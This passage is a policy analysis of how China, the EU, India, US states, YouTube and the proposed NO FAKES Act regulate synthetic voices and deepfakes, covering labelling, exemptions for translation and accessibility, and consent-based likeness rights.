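China also labels by origin, and its rules took effect before the EU's. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require one label that people can perceive and another hidden in the file's metadata. For audio, the perceptible label can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound cue at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. China makes the generating service add this label by default, whereas the EU leaves it to the publisher. Platforms in China must also check uploads for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, synthetic. The EU's Article 50 puts no such duty on platforms that only host other people's content, though the Commission urges them to preserve marks and labels.

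Chinese users can ask for output without the perceptible label. The service may agree if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep records of the transaction for at least six months. A film studio can then edit a soundtrack without an audible label, and investigators can later find out who received it. This is closer to Farid's proposal than anything in Article 50 is. It also concentrates information about speakers and their scripts in company logs, which is a serious concern because the Chinese state punishes political speech.

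California's AI Transparency Act places its main duties on providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. A 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure of the provider, system and time of creation in synthetic images, video and audio. They must also give users the option of a visible label. Under this law, the executive avatar would carry the hidden disclosure, but its publisher would not have to tell viewers anything.

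### A lawful video called a deep fake

Lawful publishers object to the term "deepfake". Most people hear it as an accusation, which is how Albert Fox Cahn used it of the mayor. European law also applies it to a chief executive who thanks the staff through an avatar, and lists that example alongside a fabricated politician's speech. DIHK's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce, reminds companies that the labelling duty can apply to them even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. A dubbing studio or small advertiser therefore has to decide whether its honest work is a deepfake before it knows whether to label it, and some will avoid the technology rather than make that decision.

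Audiences never see the term "deep fake". The public label consists of the letters "AI", with an optional word for whether a model generated or modified the content. DLA Piper reports that the Code describes disclosure as information about artificial origin, with no judgement on whether the content deserves trust. By that description, the label is no more an accusation than a note that a film uses visual effects. The official definition doesn't establish whether audiences will see it that way.

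The reply also does not answer a more practical complaint. Even if the law renamed the category, a dubbed cooking lesson would still carry the same two-letter label as a forgery of a head of state, because the rule does not consider purpose. Publishers who object to this usually propose exempting particular uses.

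## Exempt translation, accessibility and a speaker's own voice

Outside Europe, several rules exempt synthetic speech based on its purpose or whose voice it is. India's rules for online platforms exclude some editing and translation, and the exceptions in New York's and California's advertising laws include translation. YouTube lets creators clone their own voices for dubs without telling viewers. The US telephone regulator has proposed an exemption for callers with speech or hearing disabilities. The EU's exception for communication aids is narrower because it covers only the software's maker.

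### The case for exemptions

The best argument for exemptions is that some people need synthetic speech every day. Jori Fleisher's patients already face stigma when they talk through a robotic voice. A voice clone removes much of that stigma, but a spoken warning before each remark would bring some of it back, because listeners would hear that the voice was artificial before they heard the message. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, similarly warned that blunt labels under India's draft rules would stigmatise legitimate translation and captioning.

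The second argument is that consumers learn to ignore labels that appear everywhere, regardless of relevance. A coalition of business groups led by TechNet, a technology lobby, warned California's legislature of this "label fatigue" in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026). The coalition asked lawmakers to require disclosure only where a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material to the purchase. Someone who often watches dubbed videos could see many labels before seeing one on anything that called for caution.

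The coalition predicted label fatigue among audiences, but supported the prediction by citing courts, not experiments. Its members also have a commercial reason to prefer fewer labels, because some customers would think less of an advert if they knew the presenter did not exist. The argument from disability doesn't have these weaknesses. It is also much narrower, and a legislator could accept it without exempting any adverts.

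### India's three exclusions

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules with no exemptions. *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a briefing by the Indian law firm JSA, compares the draft with the final text. The draft covered more than audio and visual material, and it required a label to fill at least a tenth of the picture or a tenth of an audio recording's length, which would have meant at least six minutes for an hour-long lecture in a synthetic voice. After a public consultation, the ministry dropped the fixed size, limited the rules to audio and visual material and added three exclusions. It notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

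The rules govern "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material made or altered with a computer so that it appears "real, authentic or true" and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. This definition covers a good voice clone but not a crude robotic voice, so the rules apply to more speech as the software improves.

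The first exclusion covers routine or good-faith editing, such as noise reduction, colour correction and transcription, if it does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. The second covers documents, training materials and illustrative content, provided that nobody produces a false document or record. The third, which matters most for synthetic speech, covers the use of computers solely to "improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description, searchability or discoverability", as quoted in Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026). Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment* quotes part of a further condition, that the user must not generate, alter or manipulate any "material part" of the underlying recording.

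Subtitles easily meet both conditions because they leave the recording unchanged, but a dub in a cloned voice replaces the whole speech track. The ministry's questions and answers, condensed in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, list "translations" among the things that are not synthetically generated information, and a synthetic voice that reproduces a real person's voice among the things that are. A dub of the kind Meta produces belongs on both lists. The guidance also carries a notice that it is not a legal document, so a creator could not safely rely on either list in court.

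Lawyers have not settled whether the rules exclude AI dubbing. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026) includes "dubbing" in its summary of the exclusions, but the word does not appear in JSA's closer paraphrase or in the wording that Nishith Desai Associates quote. Dubbing by human actors never needed an exclusion, so if the word belongs in the summary, it must mean dubbing by machine. If it does not, the "material part" condition probably prevents most AI dubs from qualifying for an exclusion.

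A restored voice fits the exclusion less well because there is no underlying recording to improve, which is also the difficulty with the European list of minor changes. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on an Indian government information portal, lists assistive technology for people with disabilities among the benefits of synthetically generated information. This suggests that officials see assistive speech as welcome synthetic content that still needs a label, although "accessibility" is the first word in the exclusion.

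### What India requires of everything else

The duties apply to intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content, and to services that let users create synthetic material. A company that neglects these duties can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

Intermediaries must block four kinds of synthetic content: sexual abuse material, forged documents, content that helps people obtain weapons or explosives, and content that falsely depicts a real person or event by misrepresenting identity, voice, conduct or statements "in a manner likely to deceive". The Biden robocall closely fits the last description, and an intermediary could not make it permissible by adding a label.

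Synthetic content that is neither excluded nor banned must carry a prominent label, which for audio means a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the service that made or altered it. Intermediaries may not let users remove the label or metadata. Under MeitY's guidance, they cannot offer features such as a "remove watermark" button or an option to export a file without its metadata.

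Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders, before publication, whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if either the uploader or the check identifies it as synthetic. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) notes that this threshold covers most global platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

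The best-known provision gives an intermediary three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after receiving a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. For a complaint about nudity, impersonation or a morphed image, the limit is two hours. The exclusions don't affect these deadlines, which apply to unlawful information of every kind, synthetic or not. An accurately translated video is exempt from the label, but an authorised official who considers it defamatory or a threat to public order can still have it taken down within three hours.

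### New York and California: adverts with no actor in them

The American advertising laws grew out of actors' unions' fear that advertisers would replace their members with invented people. SAG-AFTRA, the largest of these unions, backed both laws. New York's, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously any use of a "synthetic performer", with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) lists the exceptions: adverts for films, games and similar works that themselves use synthetic performers, audio adverts, and adverts that use AI only for translation.

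New York's audio exception lets a radio advert use a wholly invented voice to recommend a mortgage without disclosing it, while an advert that pairs the same voice with an invented face needs a notice. Listeners have fewer clues than viewers that a performer is synthetic, so the exception removes disclosure for the audience most likely to need it.

California's governor signed a similar law on 16 September. *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) describes it as covering both video and audio adverts. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June defined a synthetic performer as a human-like digital figure, voice or representation that gives the impression of a human performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Suggested disclosures included "no human performer is depicted". According to Greenspoon Marder's *New York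 started it, California looks to be next*, the final bill added a requirement that the performer feature "prominently", which includes narrating on or off camera.

That definition excludes voice clones of recognisable people. If Klarna used its chief executive's avatar in a Californian advert, the law would not apply, because viewers could identify him. Earlier laws on digital replicas cover that situation by requiring the consent of the person depicted.

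The translation exception in the June text covered adverts in which the use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer". Without it, a dub in a stock voice would count as putting an invented voice into the advert. The exception applied only to human performers, so translating an invented presenter from English into Spanish would not qualify.

TechNet's coalition asked the legislature to add "or other accessibility features" to this exception, and gave audio descriptions, sign-language overlays and better captions as examples. Its concern was reasonable, because under the June wording a synthetic voice that describes the pictures to blind viewers could have counted as a synthetic performer. The advert would then have needed a notice, even though no one could mistake the description for an endorsement.

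### YouTube: whose voice is it?

YouTube's policy depends partly on who is speaking. Its current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, requires creators to disclose realistic AI content that, among other things, makes a real person appear to say something they did not. The page lists "cloning one's own voice to create voiceovers or dubs" among the minor edits that need no disclosure. Someone who has lost their speech could therefore narrate videos in a restored voice without a label, which they cannot count on being able to do in India or under Article 50.

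In April 2026 the page, then called *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, listed that exemption alongside a requirement to disclose "cloning someone else's voice to create voiceovers or dubs". That requirement was gone by October. The general rule still covers a clone that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. But if a creator licenses an actor's voice and uses the clone to narrate a documentary, viewers may not connect the voice with any particular person, so disclosure is arguably no longer required, as it was in April.

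Automatic labels weaken the exemption for one's own voice. YouTube may label a video if it contains C2PA metadata, a common form of provenance metadata, or if YouTube's systems detect AI content. Creators can usually correct a detection error, but they cannot remove a label based on C2PA metadata. A creator who makes a dub with an outside tool that adds this metadata does not have to disclose the dub under YouTube's policy, but the video may be permanently labeled anyway. This could happen often, because Europe's Code of Practice commits its signatories to attach provenance metadata.

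YouTube also cannot offer the exemption everywhere. The Indian guidance treats a clone of a real person's voice as synthetic and does not distinguish a creator's own voice from anyone else's. Unless the translation exclusion applies, YouTube therefore has to ask Indian creators for a declaration that its global policy does not require.

### Telephone calls

US telephone rules on synthetic voices require the listener's consent, not the speaker's. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024, a few weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers need a person's prior agreement to place such a call to their mobile phone, except in an emergency, and marketing calls need that agreement in writing. The rules for landlines have more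 exceptions. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

The ruling changed the law on recorded messages less than its publicity suggested, because the Act already covered them. Adams's office would have needed residents' consent to call their mobile phones even with a recording of the mayor reading in English. The ruling removed any argument that a voice clone, including one that converses live, is neither artificial nor prerecorded.

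It also covers people who cannot speak without a synthetic voice. Read literally, the Act requires Wexton to get a constituent's agreement before calling their mobile phone with her cloned voice, although a colleague with an ordinary voice could dial the same number without it. In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for calls that a person with a speech or hearing disability makes with technology designed to help them use the telephone, including AI. It also proposed requiring other AI-generated calls to disclose at the start that they use AI. The Commission had not adopted the exemption by the end of 2025, so callers could not rely on it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could decide that a patient's typed words in their own restored voice are not what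 Congress meant by an artificial voice.

The proposed exemption would be the easiest of the four carve-outs to apply. It depends on a fact about the caller that a doctor can confirm, and a dispute over it would go to a court that has time to look at the evidence.

### Is a lip-synced dub "solely" translation?

"Solely" can describe a purpose or an activity. A creator who re-renders the mouth in a video to make the translation look natural arguably has translation as their only purpose, but changing a face is plainly a different activity from turning Spanish into English. Whether the American exceptions cover a lip-synced advert depends on which reading applies, and neither Huamani's report of the New York law nor California's June text settles this.

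The purpose reading better fits the worry behind these laws, because the actor on screen was hired and paid, and the dub replaces nobody on camera. It would still not cover an advertiser who also used the software to make the actor look younger, or who changed the price and product claims for a different market, since those changes go beyond translation.

In India the answer depends less on "solely", because the user must also leave every material part of the recording unchanged. A speaker's words and voice are hard to call immaterial, and lip-sync re-rendering also changes the face. A dub that keeps the original speech audible under a stock voice, as news programmes often do with interpreters, has the best claim to the exclusion. YouTube's exemption mentions only the voice. A creator who clones their own voice and also re-renders the mouth with an outside tool makes a real person appear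 to say something they did not say, and probably has to disclose that.

Mistranslation is harder to classify. Suppose a nutritionist warns viewers in English not to combine two supplements, and the Hindi dub loses the "not". The nutritionist acted in good faith and used the software only to translate. But reversing the advice looks like manipulation of a material part, so under the Indian rules the video may lose its exclusion because of an error its maker cannot detect. YouTube describes minor edits as ones that could not mislead viewers about what actually happened, and a reversed warning fits that description poorly too. Under the American advertising laws, a bad translation is presumably still a translation, so the advertiser would keep the exception from labelling but could face an ordinary claim for misleading consumers.

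Creators have little certainty if they lose the exemption whenever the software makes a mistake. Legislators could instead tie it to things creators control, such as whether the source is a genuine recording, whether viewers can switch to the original, and whether the creator corrects reported mistranslations. Instagram's "Don't translate" option already lets viewers switch to the original, a condition the Adams calls would fail.

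### Who decides good faith, and when

Lawyers disagree about whether good faith is relevant to translation in India. In JSA's paraphrase, good faith applies to the exclusions for editing and for documents, while the exclusion for accessibility and translation depends on whether the tool is used "solely" for those purposes and whether it changes a material part of the content. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas and Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT rules on synthetic media* apply good faith, and the absence of any intention to create false records, to all three exclusions.

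If good faith does count, several people judge it in turn, starting with the uploader, who answers the platform's question about synthetic content. The platform must then check that answer before publication, using software that has access to the file and some account data but no evidence of the uploader's intent. An official may later review the content and issue a notice, and the platform then has three hours to comply. A court that could hear witnesses would come last, if at all. In California the order is reversed, because prosecutors and judges examine an advert after publication. Advertisers dislike this too, and TechNet's coalition asked for 30 days to correct mistakes and for protection where a business had documented a good-faith decision that no label was needed.

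WITNESS considers the checking stage the weakest part of the Indian rules. Its 2025 submission asked the ministry to withdraw automated verification because "AI detection is not an exact science". The ministry kept it, and WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that tools with significant error rates cannot support a legal duty. Its main objection is that when a tool makes a mistake, the rules do not require platforms to tell users about the decision or let them challenge it. WITNESS asked for notice to users, a right to contest removals, and public reports on error rates.

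The rules also encourage cautious platforms to label or remove a dub when they are unsure whether it is exempt. A platform that knowingly fails to act on unlawful synthetic content is deemed to have neglected its duties and may lose its safe harbour, while one that removes content under the rules, even with automated tools, keeps that protection. Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms to over-label for this reason and users to become desensitised to the labels, which the exclusions should prevent.

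The ministry accepted several of WITNESS's other recommendations, including the narrower scope and the end of the ten per cent label, and the group welcomed those changes. On verification, the closest thing to an official reply is a set of answers the ministry issued a day after notifying the rules. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported the ministry's assurance that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing" counts as synthetic. The answers also describe the required measures as reasonable and proportionate, and allow platforms to check metadata as well as detection signals. This addresses the complaint that the rules demand perfection from platforms, but it doesn't help a user whose lawful translation a platform has blocked.

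Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes Sahyog, a central government portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices with little transparency. The rules require a senior official to authorise each notice and a more senior one to review the notices every month. But a monthly review comes long after the three-hour deadline, and the delay may determine whether anyone sees a video about an election or a protest.

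### The six cases under purpose and own-voice rules

The New York and California laws would not affect any of the six cases as they happened, since none was an advert for goods or services that featured an invented performer. The other two written policies would apply if someone uploaded the recordings to YouTube today.

| Case | India's rules for large platforms | YouTube's own policy |
|---|---|---|
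| The dubbed creator | Disputed: excluded as translation or labelled as a voice clone | No disclosure for the voice; probably yes for lip sync with an outside tool |
| The restored voice | Probably a label, despite the accessibility exclusion | No disclosure |
| The executive avatar | Label | Disclosure |
| The Biden robocall | Banned | Disclosure, and other policies may apply |
| The Adams calls | Label, unless the translation exclusion applies | No disclosure, if the mayor's office uploads them |
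| The licensed avatar in propaganda | Banned if likely to deceive, otherwise a label | Disclosure |

The Adams calls have a good claim to both kinds of exemption because the mayor used his own voice and the software only translated his message. A regulator who accepted that description would require no notice, and the false impression the calls gave would go uncorrected.

The propaganda videos show that knowing whose voice is used does not always establish whether that person agrees with the words. YouTube's exemption works because people who clone their own voices can be presumed to agree with what the clones say. For a library avatar, agreement depends on a contract that neither the video nor the uploader's declaration would reveal.

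## Let the consent of the person depicted decide

Under a consent rule, synthetic speech in a real person's voice is lawful if that person permitted it and unlawful otherwise, regardless of its purpose or whether it is labeled. This extends the reasoning behind YouTube's own-voice exemption to everyone. A bill before the US Senate would create such a rule, Tennessee and California have narrower laws, and actors' unions negotiate consent terms with studios.

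### Why taking a voice is wrong

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that the main wrong in an objectionable deepfake is done to the person it shows. Such a deepfake uses recordings of a real person to make them appear to say things they never said and might refuse to say, unlike the convincing fictions that people accept in films and video games. The technology is not wrong in itself, because it can give speech back to people who have lost it. Deception does not fully explain the wrong either, since the family of someone with a restored voice knows the sound is artificial.

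De Ruiter's first reason why this is wrong comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools, because they have wills of their own. But Kant identified the person with the mind, so this doesn't explain why misuse of a face or voice feels worse than other ways of ignoring someone's wishes. To explain this, de Ruiter draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a person is a body rather than something that has one. Others recognise us and form their idea of us through our faces and voices, so anyone who controls a realistic copy also influences who we are to other people. One woman whose face a stranger had put into a pornographic video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

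De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to manipulate recordings of a person's face or voice into highly realistic footage that the person would object to. The right does not let people control everything that others publish about them, so it does not restrict biographers or cartoonists.

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that taking a person's likeness can be wrong even when it harms and deceives nobody. Suppose Ann owes Ben £50 and intends to pay, but Ben first steals her chequebook, forges her signature and writes himself a cheque for exactly £50. Ben receives only what he is owed, but he has still wronged Ann, because the payment was hers to authorise. Kirkpatrick thinks that generating a performance from someone's face or voice is wrong for the same reason, because it takes away their authority over what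 they are seen to do.

This argument applies to dubbing. Suppose a website dubs a doctor's interview into Portuguese in the doctor's cloned voice, without asking, and the translation is perfect, so nobody learns anything false about the doctor's opinions. On Kirkpatrick's view, the website has still forged a signature under a true statement, even though the doctor agreed to the original interview. A human interpreter speaking over the same footage would not commit this wrong, because the interpreter reports the doctor's words without simulating the doctor. Kirkpatrick draws a similar line between a painter who works from a celebrity's photograph and software that generates the celebrity.

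Kirkpatrick admits that people who don't already feel that a harmless, private deepfake is wrong may be unmoved, and calls this a stalemate of intuitions. Legislators can avoid the stalemate by regulating only what people publish. Deciding what counts as consent is harder. De Ruiter asks whether the person would object to the way they appear, but a court needs something it can check, such as a signature. A person may sign a contract and later object to a video made under it, or may be happy with a video they never signed anything for.

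### What the NO FAKES Act would require

The main American proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight. The committee replaced the whole text introduced in May, and the version described here is the one it sent to the full Senate (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

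The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The replica must appear in a recording, image or transmission in which that individual did not perform, or did perform but someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. Remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised do not count. An invented voice does not count either, unless it resembles a real one. If the resemblance is coincidental, the person can sue only if they are publicly recognised and their voice has commercial value.

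The bill does not mention dubbing, translation or assistive voices. It hardly needs to mention restored voices, because the person who uses one is also the person whose permission the bill requires. Wexton could speak anywhere in her cloned voice without a label, and she could sue if an aide typed words she had not chosen and released them as hers. Consent rules handle restored voices better than the European or Indian rules do.

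Dubbing is less clear. A cloned voice speaking Hindi is more naturally seen as a performance the speaker never gave than as an altered version of a real one. If so, the dub is a digital replica and needs permission, while a dub in a stock voice does not. A studio could argue that a faithful dub keeps the fundamental character of the performance, but that test applies to altered versions of a real performance.

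A creator who switches on Meta's translation is authorising a replica of their own voice, but not of anyone else's in the video. A creator who interviews a guest would therefore need the guest's permission before the software cloned both voices. YouTube's default setting meets the bill's requirements less well, because a licence must be in writing and signed, and a creator who never opened the settings page has signed at most the platform's general terms.

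### Licences, heirs and damages

People could license their likeness but could not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it from them in bankruptcy. A licence from a living person would last at most ten years and would need a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A licence from someone under 18 would last at most five years, need court approval and end when they turn 18. These requirements would not apply to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that covers digital replicas. A recording made under a valid licence could stay in circulation after the licence expires.

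The right would pass to heirs for ten years after death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed active public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. This condition suits the estates of performers, because the continued sale of an old film or recording counts as active use. But relatives who never license a dead parent's voice because they want nobody to clone it would lose the right to refuse after ten years.

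De Ruiter would leave such decisions to the next of kin, because they are best placed to judge what the dead person wanted, but notes that some people decide for themselves before they die. The actor Robin Williams barred commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing*, a paper on therapists who use deepfakes of dead relatives with grieving patients, recommends asking people for consent while they are alive, for instance during a terminal illness. It would make sense to ask people who bank their voices too, since the recordings will still exist after they die.

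The bill excludes replicas used in genuine news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses. Documentaries and biographical works may also use replicas, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

Liability under this bill generally requires that the publisher knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A defendant who told the audience that AI generated the voice, or that the speaker never approved it, would be as liable as one who said nothing. Article 50, by contrast, makes disclosure the publisher's main duty.

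Under the bill, an individual who publishes an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and a company at least $25,000. If the victim's losses plus the publisher's profits exceeded that minimum, the publisher would owe their total instead, and courts could add punitive damages for malice or fraud. The Biden robocall was arguably a single work however many telephones it reached, so an individual caller would owe Biden at least $5,000. Voters who stayed at home because of the call could not sue, since the right belongs only to the person whose voice the caller copied.

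| Case | Whose permission the bill would require | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The dubbed creator | The creator's, and that of anyone else whose voice the software clones | Lawful where the creator opts in; less certain where the platform dubs by default |
| The restored voice | The speaker's own | Lawful without a label |
| The executive avatar | The chief executive's | Lawful, even in a clip that omits the introduction |
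| The Biden robocall | Biden's | Unlawful, even with a disclaimer |
| The Adams calls | The mayor's | Lawful, though some residents were misled |
| The licensed avatar in propaganda | The model's, for uses that the licence describes | Depends on the wording of the licence |

The bill has broad support. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition that includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies. The committee was unanimous, but some of its members had doubts. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the duties the bill places on platforms.

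On 30 September Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator's objection is enough when a colleague asks the chamber to pass a bill without a recorded vote. The bill still awaits a vote, but it will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

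### Tennessee, California and Denmark

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first American state law written to address voice clones. It added voices to an older state law on names and likenesses, and it protects identifiable voices, whether real or simulated. It also applies to people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A general dubbing tool and a component that a researcher adds to a general video model should both be safe under that test.

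California has addressed the narrower problem of performers signing away their replicas without noticing. Under a law in force since 1 January 2025, a court will not enforce a contract term that lets an employer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in negotiating it. A performer whose lawyer negotiated a vague clause is therefore bound by it in California, whereas the NO FAKES Act would make the vague licence invalid even if the performer had a lawyer.

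The federal bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works such as films and songs. It would spare state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including the Tennessee act and, by a single day, the California rule, as well as state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. A state that wanted stronger protection for dubbing actors in films, for example, could probably no longer pass it.

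Denmark's government chose to put a likeness right for everyone in copyright law. The draft that its culture ministry published in the summer of 2025, with a planned start on 31 March 2026, would forbid people to publish realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death, and parody and satire would remain lawful. Unlike the American renewal rule, the draft would not require heirs to show that they were using the voice, so it would protect families who want to be left alone.

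### How companies write and check consent

Studios and unions wrote consent rules before most legislators did. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios requires a producer to obtain a performer's consent for a digital replica, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The NO FAKES Act and the California law use almost the same phrase. For foreign-language versions, however, the SAG-AFTRA agreement lets producers adjust a performer's lip movements and voice without separate consent. The actors' union therefore accepted, as part of a wider bargain, that AI dubbing is closer to ordinary distribution than to a new performance. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, defers to collective agreements on the form and length of licences, so a similar clause could remain largely unchanged under it.

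Companies that sell cloning to the public cannot negotiate with every customer, so they have to check consent automatically. The weakest method is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to use the voice. A stronger one requires a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. The software compares this recording with the sample to be cloned, using the same kind of speaker embeddings that researchers use to score clones, and accepts the customer if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A high threshold excludes some genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone, while a low one admits other people with similar voices.

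Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025. It found that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical barrier to cloning a voice from publicly available audio, and required only a ticked box or similar declaration. Descript required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, and Resemble AI required audio recorded live. These findings describe the market in early 2025, and PlayHT has since become part of Meta. Because two companies had stronger checks, the other four's reliance on declarations reflected a commercial choice more than a technical limit.

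A forger may be able to pass even the stronger checks by using a good clone from one company's product to read another company's consent statement, since developers compete on how closely their clones match the speaker. A company can ask for a random sentence and allow only a few seconds to read it. This stops a forger who has only old recordings, but not one with a fast cloning model. The check still prevents casual misuse, and it gives investigators a false declaration to work from.

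The same check would shut out people who have lost their natural voice, who have the best reason to clone one. Wexton could not have read a statement in the voice that ElevenLabs was about to restore. A company that serves such patients has to confirm their identity and wishes another way, such as through a doctor or a video call in which the patient types the answers. This takes staff time, and a forger could try to exploit it, but the number of patients is small enough for staff to review each request.

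### The audience has not consented to anything

The Adams calls would pass every consent test in this section, although they misled some residents. Consent tests protect the person depicted but not the listener. They can help someone who wants to mislead, because a politician has no reason to sue over a flattering clone that his own staff made.

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter makes permission one of three conditions for an acceptable deepfake, along with openness towards viewers and the absence of malicious intent. One example shows why permission and openness are not enough. An extremist politician secretly commissions a recording of himself making inflammatory remarks about a minority, and makes sure that people can recognise it as fake so that he can deny the words. He consents and listeners know the voice is artificial, but the recording still stirs up hatred and wins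 votes, as he intended.

Supporters of consent rules can reply that no single law has to address every harm. Disclosure and fraud rules can protect audiences while the likeness right protects the people depicted, and the NO FAKES Act would leave state election laws on replicas in place. The reply is sound, but supporters who make it can no longer claim that permission separates legitimate synthetic speech from impersonation. Permission separates them only when the listener's sole mistake is about whether the person depicted agreed.

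A dub that uses a celebrity's likeness is not always misleading. De Ruiter discusses a malaria campaign in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. The makers re-rendered his lips but used other people's voices, so viewers could easily tell that he was not speaking Yoruba or Kinyarwanda. If the makers had cloned his voice, viewers would have lost that clue, and the campaign would have needed both Beckham's permission and a notice.

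### When a signature covers too much

The models in the propaganda videos had signed agreements that allowed more than they had imagined. The videos clearly fail De Ruiter's test, because the models would have objected to them, but a court applying a contract has to decide what the agreement covered.

The requirement of a reasonably specific description is meant to make that question answerable. A licence for "corporate training and product videos" would not cover political propaganda, so a customer who used it to make some would be publishing an unauthorised replica. A licence for "any script a customer submits" looks too vague to be valid. But the bill does not define "reasonably specific", so vendors will look for wording broad enough to be useful and narrow enough for a court to uphold. The best compromise might be a list of forbidden subjects, starting with politics, religion and medicine.

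Even a well-drafted licence would have helped the models only a little. The bill protects companies that make general tools unless those tools are designed or marketed mainly for unauthorised replicas, so the models would have to bring their claim against the customer, who might be anonymous and abroad. The bill would also cover licensed conduct only if the licence was signed after enactment, so avatars that actors sold before then would stay under their old contracts.

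Requiring actors to approve every script would burden avatar libraries, but vendors could ask them to approve only scripts on sensitive subjects. An actor might reasonably accept the delay for a video praising a government but find it tiresome for a fire safety video.

### Takedown and lawful speech

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and the American Civil Liberties Union have warned that a notice-and-removal system will take down lawful speech. Under the U.S. Senate text, a person who finds an unauthorised replica sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that no exclusion applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as it feasibly can. Sites that host users' uploads must also use a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file, to block later uploads of the same file.

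The uploader may send a counter-notice, which requires a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person, a statement under penalty of perjury, and agreement to the authority of a federal court. The person who complained needs only an ordinary or electronic signature, and swears under penalty of perjury only when acting for somebody else. If the platform accepts the counter-notice, it waits at least 14 days and may then choose whether to restore the material. A satirist who lawfully clones a candidate's voice two weeks before an election could therefore have the clip kept offline until after the vote.

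The financial incentives also favour removal. A platform that wrongly leaves a replica online after a notice risks $25,000 for each work, or as much as $750,000 if it has not made a good-faith effort to comply, while the bill sets no penalty for removing something lawful. The bill lowers the damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. But a parody in a cloned voice is a digital replica that is lawful because it is parody, so a platform that mistook an unlawful replica for parody would get no reduction.

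Software that blocks files with matching fingerprints causes a similar problem. A forged speech has the same fingerprint whether a supporter reposts the file as genuine or a fact-checker reposts it to expose the forgery, so the software would block both. Claimants can also get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader without first persuading a judge that the material was unlawful.

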